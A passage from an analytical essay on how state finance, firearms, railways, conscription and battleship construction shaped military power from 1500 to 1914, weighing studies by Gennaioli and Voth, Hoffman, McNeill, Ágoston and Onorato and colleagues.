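Gennaioli and Voth collected the results of 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800 to find out whether money came to matter more. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and being much richer did not help. Some battles were draws, so the poorer side may not have won more than half either. After 1650 the richer side usually won, and it was up to three times as likely to win as the poorer side.

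The statistical case for a change around 1650 is weaker than this contrast suggests. When Gennaioli and Voth control for population, allies and naval battles, they have only 38 battles from before 1650 and 215 from after. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 in the earlier period and 0.62 in the later one. They call the later effect highly significant, but it is significant only at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold. The difference between the two estimates is about a third of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

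A rough conversion to the scale of the contest formula puts λ at about 0.75 before 1650 and slightly above 1 afterwards. Both are well below 3, the value at which the threat of war encourages two equal rulers to raise more taxes. Still, λ could be higher for whole wars than for single battles, because a small advantage in each battle adds up. Battles were also a small part of the fighting. In the 1670s the soldier and statesman Roger Boyle reckoned there were twenty sieges for every battle, and money may have mattered more in a siege.

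Revenue can also be a result of victory. Silesia's taxes went to Prussia because Prussia had conquered it. During the Seven Years War, Frederick the Great extracted enough from Saxony and other occupied lands to cover between a third and a half of its cost. Gennaioli and Voth take each state's revenue from the available date nearest the battle, which could be after it. A state that won for other reasons, such as better generals, would then appear to have won because it was rich.

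Skill may also have grown with spending. Hoffman attributes some of the British navy's success to its captains' long experience of combat and to a system of rewards for captains and crews. The battle data also include taxes but not loans. Wartime spending often exceeded taxes, so a state that could borrow easily might outspend one with a higher income.

Gennaioli and Voth found that a larger population made no consistent difference to who won once they accounted for revenue.

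### Which states raised more tax

The growth in taxation is much clearer than the growth in λ. The combined revenue of the major European powers rose about twentyfold between 1500 and 1780 when measured in silver, and at least thirteenfold after adjusting for silver's falling value. Gennaioli and Voth measure tax pressure as revenue per person divided by an urban worker's daily wage. In England it rose from 1.5 days' wages to 15.5. Poland's total revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to 5% in 1780, and by the end of the century its neighbours had taken all of its territory.

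Gennaioli and Voth use a state's area, its ethnic or linguistic mix and the number of separate states on its territory in 1300 to judge how divided it was. Before 1650, tax pressure fell from one half-century to the next in none of the cases for undivided states and 12.5% of those for divided states. After 1650, it fell in 12.5% of cases for undivided states and 33% for divided ones. No state with a very large territory raised high taxes per person. France could still raise more in total than a smaller, more heavily taxed country, but a large area often made taxes harder to collect.

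The most distinctive test concerns states whose neighbours were often at war. Before 1650 these states, united or divided, raised their taxes more slowly than others. After 1650 the divided states still lagged, while the united ones moved slightly ahead of the average. A simple theory that war makes states would not predict the slower growth before 1650. But the main tax analysis has only 53 observations, so dividing them by period, unity and nearby wars leaves very few in each group.

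Gennaioli and Voth claim only that the correlations fit their model, not that they have identified causes. Their measure of λ changes once every fifty years, so anything else that grew over the same three centuries, such as trade, would show a similar relationship with taxes. They do rule out one simple alternative, that people paid more because they were richer, since tax pressure rose much faster than incomes.

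### Hoffman's tournament between rulers

Gennaioli and Voth take the technology of war as given and ask how rulers responded to it. Hoffman asks why the technology kept improving, and compares Europe to a tournament in which rulers spent money on war to win territory, trade routes and glory. He points out that these rulers risked little personally. No sovereign in Austria, France, Britain, Prussia or Spain lost the throne because of defeat in a foreign war between 1500 and 1799.

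Only rulers who could raise resources easily would enter such a contest, but two are enough to drive spending very high. France and the Habsburgs did this in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and France and Britain in the eighteenth. Hoffman's *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) adds learning by doing, meaning that armies and gunmakers improved with practice. An invention gave its owner a lead until rivals copied it, as they copied Dutch volley fire. Copying gave every side better weapons, but it did not make it any cheaper to keep competing.

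Rivalry alone does not explain the progress, because eighteenth-century south-east Asia and nineteenth-century Latin America had military rivalries but little innovation. European rulers also had more money to spend. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a review of Hoffman's later book of that name, reports that these rulers collected much more revenue per person than rulers elsewhere, although the figures for China and other countries are patchy. In *Cliometric Approaches to War*, Eloranta and Hoffman count new ways of raising money as a key part of Europe's military advantage.

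China provides some support for the tournament theory. Gunpowder and firearms appeared there in periods when the empire had broken up into rival states, but China was united for nearly three quarters of the time between 221 BC and the nineteenth century. The historian Kenneth Chase offers a different explanation, which is that China's main enemies were nomads on horseback, against whom early firearms were of little use. Hoffman accepts that this mattered, but argues that a divided China would have contained states whose main enemies were not nomads.

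The tournament also depends on no one winning it outright. If one ruler had conquered all of western Europe, that ruler would have had much less reason to keep improving cannon and muskets. The historian Paul Kennedy, whose account Hoffman builds on, argues that Europe's open arms markets helped prevent this, because no country could keep the best weapons to itself long enough to establish an empire. If Kennedy is right, the spread of military technology helped protect the great powers from each other, even as the cost of using it pushed poorer and more divided states out of the contest.

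## Firearms in the Ottoman Empire, Mughal India and Japan

No ruler conquered all of western Europe in the age of cannon and muskets, but some very large states formed elsewhere. The Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453 and Egypt in 1517, the Mughals began their conquest of India in 1526, and three successive warlords unified Japan by about 1600. All of them used guns, and if guns centralize power by themselves, they should have had much the same effect in all three places.

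### The "gunpowder empires" thesis

The historian Marshall Hodgson coined the term "gunpowder empires" for the Ottoman Empire, Safavid Persia and Mughal India. His colleague William McNeill, in *The Age of Gunpowder Empires, 1450-1800* (1989), argues that central governments united large territories wherever they monopolized the new siege artillery. As in France, heavy guns let a ruler take the fortresses of rebellious lords who could not afford such guns.

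Russia is the clearest example in the essay. Ivan III, who became grand duke of Moscow in 1462, acquired a few siege guns and conquered almost all the other Russian principalities. His men could move the guns by barge along the rivers, and by sleigh from one river to the next in winter, so almost every fortified town was within reach. In western Europe, however, no single ruler controlled the supply of guns, and bastioned fortresses soon made siege guns less effective.

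This argument depends on the ruler having siege guns when the local lords have none. Even where anyone can buy the guns, the lords may be unable to afford them if the entry cost is high enough. The argument fails if the lords can pool their money, hire their own gunners or find a cheaper way to defend themselves.

McNeill also has doubts about the thesis. He ends his essay by questioning whether "gunpowder empire" describes anything these states had in common, and concludes that nothing in the technology dictated how people used it. He would almost drop the Safavids from the list. Their state began as a religious movement with an army of tribal cavalry. The court built up its own artillery and infantry only under Shah Abbas (1587–1629), as a counterweight to the tribal chiefs. Abbas's successors could not keep this up, and the state later broke apart.

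### Ottoman foundries and salaried soldiers

The Ottoman Empire fits the thesis best, because it had the money and the workshops to use artillery on a large scale. The historian Gábor Ágoston has studied the account books of its foundries, powder mills and saltpetre works. His chapter in Jeremy Black's *Global Military Transformations* (2023) describes an arms industry that was self-sufficient well into the eighteenth century. The Imperial Cannon Foundry in Constantinople cast hundreds of guns a year, weighing 300 to 600 tonnes in total. Eighteen provincial foundries met local needs, which saved the cost of hauling guns from the capital. The empire's powder mills could make 600 to 970 tonnes a year in the sixteenth century.

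Ágoston finds that most Ottoman guns were small and medium field pieces, which the Ottomans cast from bronze much like Europe's. Earlier historians often wrote that they relied on clumsy giant cannon and European imports, and that Islamic conservatism held them back. In *Firearms and Military Adaptation* (2014), Ágoston instead describes them as flexible and pragmatic in improving the weapons they acquired. The janissaries, the sultan's salaried infantry, fired their muskets row by row as early as 1526, which casts doubt on the usual account that the Dutch invented the technique in 1594.

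It is harder to say how much guns contributed to Ottoman conquests. Mehmed II brought the largest cannon anyone had yet used to the siege of Constantinople, but he also had stone-throwing engines, skilled miners, better supplies and far more men, and no relief army came. At Çaldıran in 1514 the Ottomans beat the Safavids, who used no firearms in the battle. That victory shows at most that guns helped against an enemy without them. Only about half of the 10,000 janissaries had guns, and the Ottomans outnumbered the Safavids two to one. The shah also let them set up a fortified line of wagons and then ordered his cavalry to charge it.

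The war against the Mamluks of Egypt is a better test of scale, since both sides had guns. At Marj Dabiq in 1516 the Mamluks brought dozens of field guns and some musketeers, but they could not match Ottoman firepower. Large returns to scale could explain the Ottoman victory, but so could bad luck, since the Mamluk sultan died halfway through the battle and the governor of Aleppo defected with his troops.

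Conquest made later wars easier for the Ottomans to pay for. The treasury's cash income rose from about 1.3 million gold ducats in 1509 to 4.9 million in 1527–28, and Egypt provided 42% of the later figure.

The sultans also centralized power within the state, mainly through appointments and pay. After taking Constantinople, Mehmed replaced viziers from the Turkish aristocracy with men from his slave household. He enlarged the salaried army and put the semi-independent frontier lords under his provincial administration. None of this required cannon, although his victory made it politically easier.

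This control weakened as firearms spread, which suggests that firearms themselves had not produced it. The salaried army grew from about 21,700 men in 1574 to 100,000 in 1687, and the government struggled to pay for it. McNeill writes that, as American silver pushed up prices, the government let janissaries work for a living between campaigns. By 1700, according to Ágoston, many janissaries were craftsmen and shopkeepers, civilians had bought their way into the corps, and only about a third of the men on the payroll could go on campaign.

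In the sixteenth century, Süleyman I routinely mobilized 60,000 professional troops. The Ottoman government later came to rely on the private armies of provincial governors and local notables. It could still field 80,000 to 90,000 men in the 1690s, but many of them now served these governors and notables.

Ottoman armies lost most of the battles in the war of 1683–99 against the Habsburgs and their allies. McNeill blames a Muslim tradition that valued cavalry too highly to shift to infantry. That explanation fits poorly with Ágoston's finding that the Ottomans had about the same proportion of infantry as the Habsburgs. In his account, they had enough guns and powder, but the troops needed to complement these weapons were of lower quality and unprepared for field battles.

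### Mughal cannon and village muskets

Babur, a prince from Central Asia, founded the Mughal Empire by defeating the sultan of Delhi at Panipat in 1526. He placed cannon and musketeers behind a line of wagons, as the Ottomans did. *Introduction of Gun And Gun Powder in India* (Rezavi's Blast from the Past, 2021) summarizes evidence from the historian Iqtidar Alam Khan that several Indian states had by then used firearms of some kind for 50 to 75 years, although people often credit Babur with bringing guns to India. The Lodis, the dynasty he defeated, were among those who already had them, though Babur's guns may have been better.

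Historians disagree about how much cannon helped Babur's successors. McNeill argues that his grandson Akbar, who ruled from 1556 to 1605, had siege guns that could destroy even the strongest refuge of a defeated enemy. Pratyay Nath, in another chapter of Black's collection, replies that artillery had little role in Mughal sieges. Indian fortresses usually stood on hilltops or in forests, and much of the country lacked navigable rivers like those that had carried Moscow's guns. On the Deccan plateau in the south, artillery helped the defender, because builders responded to cannon by raising walls and mounting guns on tall platforms, where the extra range kept besiegers at a distance. McNeill accepts that the Mughals never had a secure hold on hilly regions, so his claim is more plausible for the northern plains.

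Akbar's government became much more centralized, which Nath attributes to administrative reforms. The earlier sultans of Delhi had paid their commanders with the right to collect taxes from a piece of land, and families often kept that land for generations. In the 1540s the Afghan ruler Sher Shah and his son introduced a new system of tax assessment. They also branded cavalry horses, which made it harder for commanders to cheat on the number or quality they supplied. Akbar went further by giving each commander a numerical rank that set his salary and how many horsemen he had to supply, moving most commanders to new lands every few years, and choosing the commander of each fortress. Some of the nobles rebelled in 1580–81, and he had to make concessions. The reforms cannot have depended on Mughal artillery, because they began under Sher Shah, a rival who had driven Akbar's father out of India.

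Muskets spread very differently. India had plenty of iron and saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder, and village blacksmiths made matchlock muskets in large numbers. Many peasants farmed from April to September and hired themselves out as soldiers in the winter. Most of these part-time soldiers were archers in the fifteenth century, but more and more later took up muskets. Some communities specialized in musketry and served in the armies of large states. Others, including the Sikhs and the Baluchis, used muskets to fight the state.

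Khan (2004), in *Gunpowder and Firearms*, connects the spread of muskets among peasants with growing rural militancy and the later decline of the Mughal Empire. But he also argues that muskets helped the government control the empire's internal resources, and one chapter treats the matchlock as an instrument of centralization.

A village with guns could weaken the empire without defeating its army, by making taxes more expensive to collect. Suppose a village owes 1,000 rupees in tax, and each soldier sent to collect it costs the government 5 rupees. If the villagers have no guns and 50 soldiers are enough, the government keeps 750 rupees. If villagers with forty muskets behind a mud wall force it to send 150 soldiers, it keeps 250. If it has to send 200, it keeps nothing. Even if the army won every fight, a government that faced this in thousands of villages would lose the revenue that paid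 for the army.

Muskets are less convincing as the main cause of the empire's collapse. Peasants were already armed with bows before they had muskets. Muskets were also spreading through the villages while the empire was still expanding, and its central government remained fairly effective until after 1707. McNeill instead emphasizes the Mughals' dependence on horses and horsemen from north of the mountains, neither of which did well in the Indian climate. The historian Jos Gommans, whose work Nath discusses, calls this period a "false dawn of gunpowder" in India, because cavalry dominated warfare there until the mid-eighteenth century. Khan's argument is therefore better at explaining why some regions were hard to tax than why the empire collapsed when it did.

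### Muskets and disarmament in Japan

Three Portuguese adventurers landed in Japan from a Chinese ship in 1543. McNeill recounts that the local lord bought their matchlock guns and ordered his swordsmith to copy them. Japanese smiths, the best swordmakers in the world, had little trouble making guns in quantity. No central government had real power over the warring lords, so nobody could stop guns from spreading, and by the 1560s they had begun to play a part in the lords' battles.

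Samurai, the hereditary warrior class, trained for years with the bow and sword, but a farmer could quickly learn to fire a matchlock. Lords could therefore turn farmers into useful soldiers. In 1575 massed musketeers were decisive in the victory of Oda Nobunaga, the first of Japan's three unifiers, at Nagashino. McNeill puts their number at 10,000, although 3,000 is a more common figure. A single musket was cheap, but supplying thousands of men with muskets, powder, food and pay was expensive, which gave an advantage to lords with more land and money.

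Muskets probably made Japan's unification faster, but they did not cause the struggle between the lords, and one lord might have won it with older weapons. Muskets were also not enough to defeat a large foreign power. When Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the second unifier, invaded Korea in 1592, his army included units of musketeers. The Koreans began making similar guns, and China sent an army that relied on cavalry, crossbows and overwhelming numbers. The Japanese withdrew in 1598.

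At home, the unifiers tried to prevent others from using muskets against them. In 1588 Hideyoshi ordered farmers to hand over their weapons, including guns. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power after his death, began to restrict the making and use of guns in 1607, and by 1625 they had an effective monopoly on gunmaking. But they did not disarm the whole country, and handguns were important again when Japanese Christians rebelled in 1637. After the shogun's forces crushed that revolt, guns had little military importance in Japan until American warships arrived in 1853.

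McNeill attributes Japan's restrictions on gunmaking to the samurai's dislike of a weapon that let commoners kill them, the long peace and an attachment to swords. Hideyoshi had already subdued most of Japan when he disarmed the farmers. The restrictions on gunmaking came only after unification, so they cannot have caused it, but they helped the shoguns keep the power they had won. European kings could not have restricted gunmaking safely, because a neighbour who kept making guns might have invaded.

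The Mughals never gained this kind of control over village gunmakers. They also had a reason not to try, since armed villages supplied many of India's soldiers for hire. The shoguns had no more wars to fight and did not need such recruits.

### The smallest useful force

Siege artillery tended to favour central governments, except where geography or new fortifications made it ineffective, because a lord who could afford only a tenth of a siege train could not break into a fortress. A matchlock, by contrast, was useful even to a single peasant, and the government could not rely on its price to keep it out of the villages.

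The number of guns people needed also depended on their goal. A few dozen muskets could make a village too expensive to tax, while a lord needed thousands of musketeers, and the income to support them, to conquer a province. Cheap muskets could therefore help the largest lords in Japan defeat their rivals and villagers in India resist an empire.

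## Railways, conscription and mobilization, 1859–1918

By 1800 several European states had the money and the people to raise very large armies, but they could not feed them in the field for long, because food had to come from the surrounding land or follow in wagons. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that an army of a million men would soon have starved. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they had to leave each district before its food ran out.

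Wagons were of limited help because the horses also had to be fed. Suppose that four horses pull a tonne of food, travel 20 kilometres a day and each eat 10 kilograms of the load a day. If the army is 100 kilometres from its depot, the horses eat 400 kilograms on the round trip and the army gets 600. If it is 250 kilometres away, the horses eat the entire load.

This limit gave small states some protection. Suppose a state of 40 million people and a state of 5 million can each mobilize a tenth of their population, but the land they are fighting over can feed only 100,000 men on each side. Each state sends 100,000 men and has an even chance of winning. If the limit disappears, the larger state can send 4 million men against 500,000, and at λ = 1 its chance of winning rises to 89%. Better supply can therefore favour large states even if λ stays the same.

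Small states with money had also been able to hire foreign soldiers. Onorato and colleagues cite estimates that foreigners made up about half of the Dutch army in the seventeenth century, and over four fifths of the forces under Swedish command in some battles of the Thirty Years War. But no small state could hire enough mercenaries to match an army of millions.

### How a state mobilized a mass army

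The Prussian system, which most of Europe later copied, started with conscription. From 1867, men in the North German Confederation, a union of states under Prussian leadership, served three years in the army, four in the reserve and five in a second-line force called the Landwehr. With 100,000 recruits a year and no losses, this would produce 300,000 active soldiers, 700,000 with the reserve and 1.2 million with the Landwehr. In peacetime, the government had to house and pay only the first 300,000.

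Reservists are useful only if they can reach the front in time. The telegraph cut the time needed to call up Prussia's reservists from five days to one. They reported to their units and collected their equipment, and each unit then travelled on its own train. The General Staff, which planned Prussia's wars, had to work out the timetables years in advance, because one late train could hold up every train behind it. It set up a railway section in 1864.

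The number of railway lines to the frontier also mattered. Before the war of 1866, Prussia had five lines leading towards Bohemia and Austria had one. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the Prussian General Staff, estimated that Austria would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men there, while he could be ready in 25. Austria started mobilizing three weeks before Prussia but lost that lead because it took six weeks and Prussia took three. Politics also slowed the Austrians down. Their government stationed regiments far from home so that the troops would be willing to put down local revolts, which meant many reservists had to travel a long way to join them.

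Railways were much better at bringing armies to the border than at supplying them beyond it. In 1866 trains delivered food faster than anyone could unload it, and 18,000 tons went to waste in railway wagons while Prussian soldiers in Bohemia went hungry.

### France against the German states in 1870

In 1870 France had about 38 million people, about as many as the German states it fought had combined. France had the better rifle. In 1866 Prussian infantry with the breech-loading Dreyse rifle had fired about four times as fast as Austrians with muzzle-loaders. The French army adopted its own breech-loader, the Chassepot, that same year. Its sights went up to 1,200 metres, about twice the range of the Dreyse.

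The two sides' railways were also comparable. According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, Prussia had the world's fourth densest network and France the fifth. French lines fanned out from Paris, while most German lines ran north to south or east to west, and the east-west lines proved the most useful.

On paper, France had 910,000 men at the start of the war and the Germans had 938,000. But the French total included 417,000 men of the Garde Mobile, a militia with very little training. Without the Garde Mobile and the German Landwehr, France had 493,000 regulars and reservists and the Germans had 730,000.

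Prussia ordered mobilization on 15 July 1870. By 3 August, 19 days later, nine railway lines had brought 380,000 men to three assembly areas, ready to advance. The General Staff had practised this, cutting the time from 32 days in its first exercise, in 1867, to 20 days by 1870.

The French railway companies did nearly as well. Their first troop train left Paris within 24 hours of the government's order, and they carried 300,000 men in the 19 days to 4 August. But the French army sent regiments to the frontier before their reservists had joined them, so understrength units and stray reservists competed for the same trains. Officers at Metz left supplies in the wagons, which blocked the station. One general telegraphed from Belfort that he could find neither his brigade nor his commander. A Weapons and Warfare article on the French staff contrasts this confusion with Moltke's railway section.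 According to the article, France did not appoint a commission to organize its military railways until 1869. The commission's plan lapsed after the war minister died. Weapons and Warfare also cites the railway historian Edwin Pratt's estimate that the Germans captured 16,000 French railway wagons during the war.

On 2 August about 30,000 French troops drove 1,400 Prussian infantry out of Saarbrücken, just across the border, but the French army was not ready to advance further. Two days later the Germans invaded France. At Gravelotte on 18 August they had about 188,000 men against 113,000 French. Napoleon III surrendered at Sedan in early September with about 100,000 men, and another 170,000 surrendered at Metz in October.

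Better German artillery, as well as faster mobilization, contributed to these defeats. The Germans had steel breech-loading guns from Krupp that fired shells which exploded on impact, while the French had bronze muzzle-loaders with less reliable time fuses. At Gravelotte the Prussian Guard lost about 8,000 men attacking uphill against Chassepot rifles, and German artillery did much to rescue the attack. At Sedan German guns on the surrounding hills bombarded the trapped French army. Artillery may have mattered as much as numbers in these battles, although the Germans needed enough men to surround the French.

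French commanders also wasted good opportunities. At Mars-la-Tour on 16 August, a Prussian corps of about 30,000 men spent the morning blocking the retreat of an army around four times its size. Marshal Bazaine failed to break through. Slow mobilization cannot explain his decision to withdraw towards Metz, where the Germans trapped him.

After Sedan, the new French republic raised fresh armies. Over the whole war France deployed about 2 million men, half a million more than the Germans, but many of the new soldiers had hardly any training and the best officers were already prisoners. A large population was of little use without trained reserves and a staff to organize it.

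The two sides were so similar in size that the war provides little evidence about whether railways favoured large states. It fits Horowitz's point about Prussian organization better. France copied that organization. It stopped letting conscripts pay for a replacement in 1872, and it put an army officer and a railway manager in joint charge of military traffic on each main network. Once the great powers had similar systems, differences in population and industry mattered more.

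### Army sizes in thirteen great powers, 1600–2000

To test how much railways mattered, Onorato and colleagues collected the army sizes of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They used 443 observations, each giving the size of one power's army in a year when it was at war, and left out reserves, colonial troops and police. They looked for changes after three dates: 1789, when the French Revolution began; 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways in its war against Austria in Italy; and 1970, when modern cruise missiles were becoming practical.

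| Change after | Army size | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | −24,000 (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |
| 1859 | +2,031,000 | +2.1 points |
| 1970 | −1,166,000 | −2.0 points |

*Changes in wartime forces, comparing each great power with itself, from Onorato and colleagues.*

The increase after 1859 is very large compared with the average of 1.6% of their people that the great powers mobilized in eighteenth-century wars. But the method compares all the years before 1859 with all the years after it, including both world wars. The average was only 1.7% in the nineteenth century and doubled to 3.4% in the twentieth. Only Britain had data complete enough for a method that estimates the break dates from the data, and it found breaks in 1914 and 1954. Railways may have made mass armies possible decades before any country raised the largest ones.

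Onorato and colleagues attribute the fall after 1970 to precision weapons, which let a state hit distant targets without sending many soldiers. This part of their argument is less secure, because few great powers fought wars after 1970 and the link with cruise missiles disappears when both world wars are left out.

A more direct test uses the length of each country's railways. Each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time. Once the analysis included track, the jump in army size after 1859 shrank from 2 million to about 220,000, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

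Railways explain less of the change in the share of the population in the army. Controlling for railway length reduced the estimated increase after 1859 from 2.1 to 1.2 percentage points, leaving over half of it unexplained. The remaining increase was still statistically significant, although Onorato and colleagues write in their introduction that it was not. When they also adjusted for everything that affected all countries in the same year, railway length was still linked to army size but no longer to the share of the population in the army.

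They also analysed 60 countries from 1816 to 2000 and found a smaller effect of 7,000 to 11,000 soldiers per thousand kilometres of railway. None of these tests measures who won, so they support only the first half of the argument that railways favoured larger states, which is that railways allowed larger armies.

Conscription was much older than railways. France used it occasionally in the seventeenth century, and Russia had it from at least 1721, but most early systems let the rich avoid service. Universal conscription did not exempt property owners or let men buy a replacement. It was correlated with longer railways, but conscription in general was not. Austria adopted universal conscription in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916. It gave central governments a direct claim on almost every young man, but also gave conscripts more leverage to demand political rights.

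### Did governments build railways in order to have large armies?

If governments that wanted large armies also built more railways, army size and track length would rise together even if railways had no effect on army size. In response, Onorato and colleagues cite the economic historian Dan Bogart, who found that governments facing military threats tended to nationalize their railways but then built less new track than countries with private networks. In his sample, private companies still owned 93% of all track in 1860 and 74% in 1900. Governments did influence where lines went, which is one reason Onorato and colleagues measured only the total length of track.

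In an earlier draft, Onorato and colleagues used the railways of neighbouring countries that were not great powers to predict how much track each great power would have, and the results held. This helps only if those neighbours' railways had no connection with the great power's army except through its own railways. They may well have had one, because industry and fear of war spread across borders.

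Industrial growth is harder to rule out than deliberate military planning as another explanation for larger armies, because it paid for railways and also produced the steel, rifles and tax revenue that those armies needed. Adjusting for income per person deals with only part of this problem. Onorato and colleagues therefore compared the British army with the British navy, since railways can supply soldiers on land but do much less for sailors. Between 1813 and 1917 the army grew by 1,231% and the navy by just over 150%. This comparison rules out causes that would have affected both equally, such as general economic growth, but not the possibility that Britain simply needed more soldiers to fight in the trenches.

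### Posen's explanation: nationalism

The political scientist Barry Posen thinks that mass armies depended on nationalism. He argues that competition between states led governments to promote nationalism in schools and in the army, because motivated soldiers keep fighting despite heavy losses and need less supervision. The encyclopedia article *War and Nationalism* (2015) quotes his view that the first mass army, that of revolutionary France, "depended ultimately upon a political revolution". In 1793 France declared a levée en masse, a call on the whole nation to help defend the country.

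The French army grew after the Revolution, but less than its reputation suggests. According to Onorato and colleagues, it reached 732,000 men in 1794, which was twice its peak in the 1740s and 2.7% of the population. By 1797 the share had fallen to 1.4%, which was normal for the eighteenth century. Napoleon's army had 800,000 men in 1812, but he let rich conscripts buy replacements, and *Drafting the Great Army* (Rouanet and Piano, 2023) describes widespread draft evasion. In 1918 the French army was 6.6 times as large as in 1812.

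But army size may be the wrong way to test Posen's idea. An army that loses 200,000 men in a year and replaces them all does not grow, but it can fight for much longer than one that cannot replace its losses. Cederman, Warren and Sornette (2011) counted battle deaths instead in *Testing Clausewitz*, using 118 wars involving major powers between 1495 and 1997. They found that the largest wars became much deadlier, and dated the change to between 1770 and 1810, long before railways. They concluded that nationalism helped states mobilize more people, and that neither population growth nor better weapons can explain the shift.

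Their own list of wars also raises a problem for this explanation. Between 1815 and 1914, while nationalism was spreading across Europe, no war on the list killed more than 285,000 people in battle. The Thirty Years' War had killed about 2 million. Railways do not explain the timing either, since they had already spread widely by 1870.

The two explanations are compatible. Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, on the theory that states instil national loyalty mainly through schools. Literacy alone had no clear link with army size, but in countries with a lot of railway track, higher literacy was associated with larger armies. This combined effect was positive in all four versions of the test and statistically significant in three. Nationalism may have made more people willing to serve, while railways determined how many of them an army could feed. Governments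 may also have expanded schooling because they wanted better soldiers, which would fit Posen's account.

### From mobilization to shell production, 1914–1918

In August 1914 the German railways moved about three million men in some 11,000 trains. France mobilized more than three million in 17 days, and this time its trains ran to plan. France had about 40 million people to Germany's 67 million, but kept up by training roughly four fifths of its eligible young men, while Germany trained about half. Russia had more people than France and Germany combined, but its railways were sparse and its reservists lived far apart. The German war plan relied on defeating France in about six weeks, before the Russian army was ready.

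The plan failed, and by the end of the year the armies in the west were stuck in trenches. Railways could now feed millions of men, because the front stayed close to the stations. Defenders could also bring up reinforcements by rail faster than an attacker could advance on foot, which made it hard for even a much larger army to break through.

The armies then ran short of shells. Governments had expected to fight mostly with ammunition stockpiled before the war. French factories were making about 10,000 shells a day for the army's main field gun when the war began, and in September 1914 the army asked for 100,000. In May 1915, reports that a British attack had failed for lack of shells helped bring down the British government. A new Ministry of Munitions converted factories, built new ones and hired large numbers of women. British output rose from about half a million shells in 1914 to 6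 million in 1915 and over 45 million in 1916.

Russia had the most soldiers but suffered the worst shortages. In 1915 some of its infantry went to the front without rifles, and the army retreated hundreds of kilometres. The historian Norman Stone argues that poor organization was as much to blame as a lack of factories. When the fortress of Novogeorgievsk fell in August 1915, it had close to a million shells inside.

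Allies could make up for some of a state's industrial weakness. Germany occupied much of France's coal and iron country, but France increased its shell production with British coal and American steel. These supplies reached France because Britain had built the stronger navy. The Ottoman Empire had very little industry, but with German money and weapons it fought on three and sometimes four fronts until 1918.

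### What Belgium and Serbia could copy

Belgium had about 7.5 million people, one of the densest railway networks in the world and an important arms industry. It could copy almost everything in the Prussian system except Prussia's size. It introduced general conscription only in 1913, too late to build up many trained reserves, and its field army in August 1914 had about 117,000 men. The forts around Liège delayed the Germans for several days before heavy howitzers destroyed them. Belgium's arms factories were in the same area, so it lost them almost immediately, whereas a larger country could lose a province and keep making weapons elsewhere. The Belgian army held a small corner of the country until 1918, behind flooded fields and with French and British support.

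Serbia had few railways and about 4.5 million people, but many of its men had fought in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. It called up over 400,000 soldiers, close to a tenth of its population, a share that matched those of the great powers. It defeated two Austro-Hungarian invasions in 1914, partly because most of Austria-Hungary's army was fighting Russia.

Serbia could not make enough shells. By November 1914 it was running out of them, and it could counter-attack in December only after a shipment arrived from France. In October 1915 Germany, Austria-Hungary and Bulgaria attacked together and overran the country. Roughly 150,000 soldiers escaped across the mountains of Albania to the coast, where Allied ships picked them up. France gave them new weapons, and in September 1918 they helped break through the Bulgarian lines north of Salonika.

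## Dreadnought battleships and shipbuilding capacity, 1906–1914

Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906. The design was easy to copy, and by August 1914 nine navies had at least one ship of the same type. But few countries could build a modern battleship, which cost about £2 million and took two or three years to complete. Rifles and shells, by contrast, were useful even in small shipments, so Serbia could stay in the war with whatever France sent it.

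### What HMS Dreadnought changed

Battleships built around 1900 usually had four 12-inch guns and a mixture of smaller ones. HMS Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns and no medium ones, which made aiming and storing ammunition easier. Eight of the ten could fire to the same side, twice as many as on earlier ships. Dreadnought was also the first battleship with steam turbines. According to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), these let it cruise at almost 21 knots, while older battleships could do 15 to 18 knots and risked breaking down if they kept that up for long.

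Neither idea was secret. The Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had published a proposal for an all-big-gun ship in 1903, and the American, Italian and Japanese navies were already planning their own. Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, wanted Britain to have one first. Work on the hull began on 2 October 1905, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1909), the official record of debates, and the ship entered service in December 1906. The first two American equivalents took more than three years to build.

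That record is slightly misleading, because the builders used guns and turrets meant for other ships. The trade journal *Engineering* reported that the Dreadnought's gun mountings took nearly nine months longer to make than the ship itself, according to an extract in the newspaper archive Papers Past.

Germany had its first dreadnought in service by late 1909. Germany copied HMS Dreadnought's uniform heavy guns but kept piston engines. Brazil had two dreadnoughts by 1910, both built in British yards. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* lists twelve 12-inch guns on each, two more than HMS Dreadnought had, and a speed of over 21 knots.

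The dreadnought hurt Britain most because Britain had the most old battleships. In 1904 it had 39 battleships built or under construction and Germany had 24, according to 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914 Armament Policy*. Britain's lead in dreadnoughts was only the three years it took Germany to follow. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, compared the older ships to factory machinery in a speech to Parliament in March 1909 (Hansard, 1909). He said they still worked, but every improvement brought forward the day when they would be worth scrapping. Other navies were about to build dreadnoughts anyway, so Britain could probably have delayed the loss of its advantage by only a year or two, though critics blamed Fisher for throwing it away.

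### Slipways, armour and gun mountings

To build a dreadnought, a shipyard needed a slipway large enough to hold the hull. McKenna said that Germany had almost no such slipways in 1907 but had 14 two years later, with three more under construction. Slipways were therefore a temporary obstacle for an industrial country.

McKenna explained that Britain could build hulls and engines faster than guns, gun mountings and armour, because merchant shipping also needed hulls and engines, while the rest was useful only for war. A mounting is the machinery that turns a turret, raises its guns and lifts shells to them from deep inside the ship. Only a few British firms made mountings, and one newspaper report of the time, held by the National Library of New Zealand, said they could make enough for about eight dreadnoughts a year at most.

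In Germany most of this work went to one company, Krupp, which spent over 28 million marks (about £1.4 million) on enlarging its Essen works between 1903 and 1908. The Spectator (1909) reported a claim by the Conservative MP Arthur Lee that Krupp could make more armour, guns and mountings than all the large British firms combined.

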